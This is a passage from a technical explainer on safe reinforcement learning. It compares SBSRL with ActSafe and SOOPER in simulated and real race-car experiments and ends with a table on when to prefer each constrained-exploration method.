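On Pendulum, Vignola and colleagues compared SBSRL with two versions of ActSafe, one that explored for three episodes before pursuing reward and one that explored for five. Over five runs, SBSRL reached good performance sooner. But Pendulum favours SBSRL because a policy that pursues reward there is informative from the first episode. The researchers did not repeat the comparison on a task such as sparse Cartpole, where ActSafe's exploration phase had helped it find rewards that a greedy learner missed.

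They also compared the neural-network version with SOOPER on five simulated tasks, including a humanoid, a four-legged robot and a race car. They ran each method 25 times, repeating the offline training five times on the same recorded data with different random seeds and continuing five times from each result. SBSRL stayed safe in every episode and earned more than the safe alternatives. SOOPER's prior policy came from SBSRL's offline training, which gave both methods the same starting point but may not have been the best prior policy for SOOPER.

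On the real race car, SBSRL improved on its starting policy over 75 episodes and kept collisions within the budget. Neither team has published a comparison of SOOPER and ActSafe, so the experiments don't show which of the two performs better.

### When to prefer each method

Explore-then-commit is still the natural choice if the reward is not known until later, if one exploration phase can serve many tasks, or if the robot can practise where lost reward does not matter. Otherwise, the choice of method depends largely on what the designer already has.

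| Method | Prior knowledge | Safety guarantee | Regret guarantee | Prefer it to explore-then-commit if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP, DOPE | a baseline policy and its cost | expected cost within budget in every episode | cumulative | there are few states and one task that runs for a long time |
| OptPess-PrimalDual | the cost of some safe policy | bounded total violation, as a soft count | cumulative | no safe policy is at hand and some early violations are acceptable |
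| StepMix | a baseline policy | reward above a floor in every episode | cumulative | a working system must not earn much less while it learns |
| E4 | limits on how unknown states can behave | constraints hold throughout learning | none; finds a near-optimal policy in polynomial time | the learner can get back from unfamiliar states |
| SOOPER | a prior policy that is safe in every initial model | expected cost within budget in every episode | cumulative | a cautious controller exists and can take over at any moment |
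| SBSRL | a class of models with a policy that is safe in all of them | expected cost within budget in every episode | simple | rewarding routes are also informative, or nobody can choose $n^*$ |
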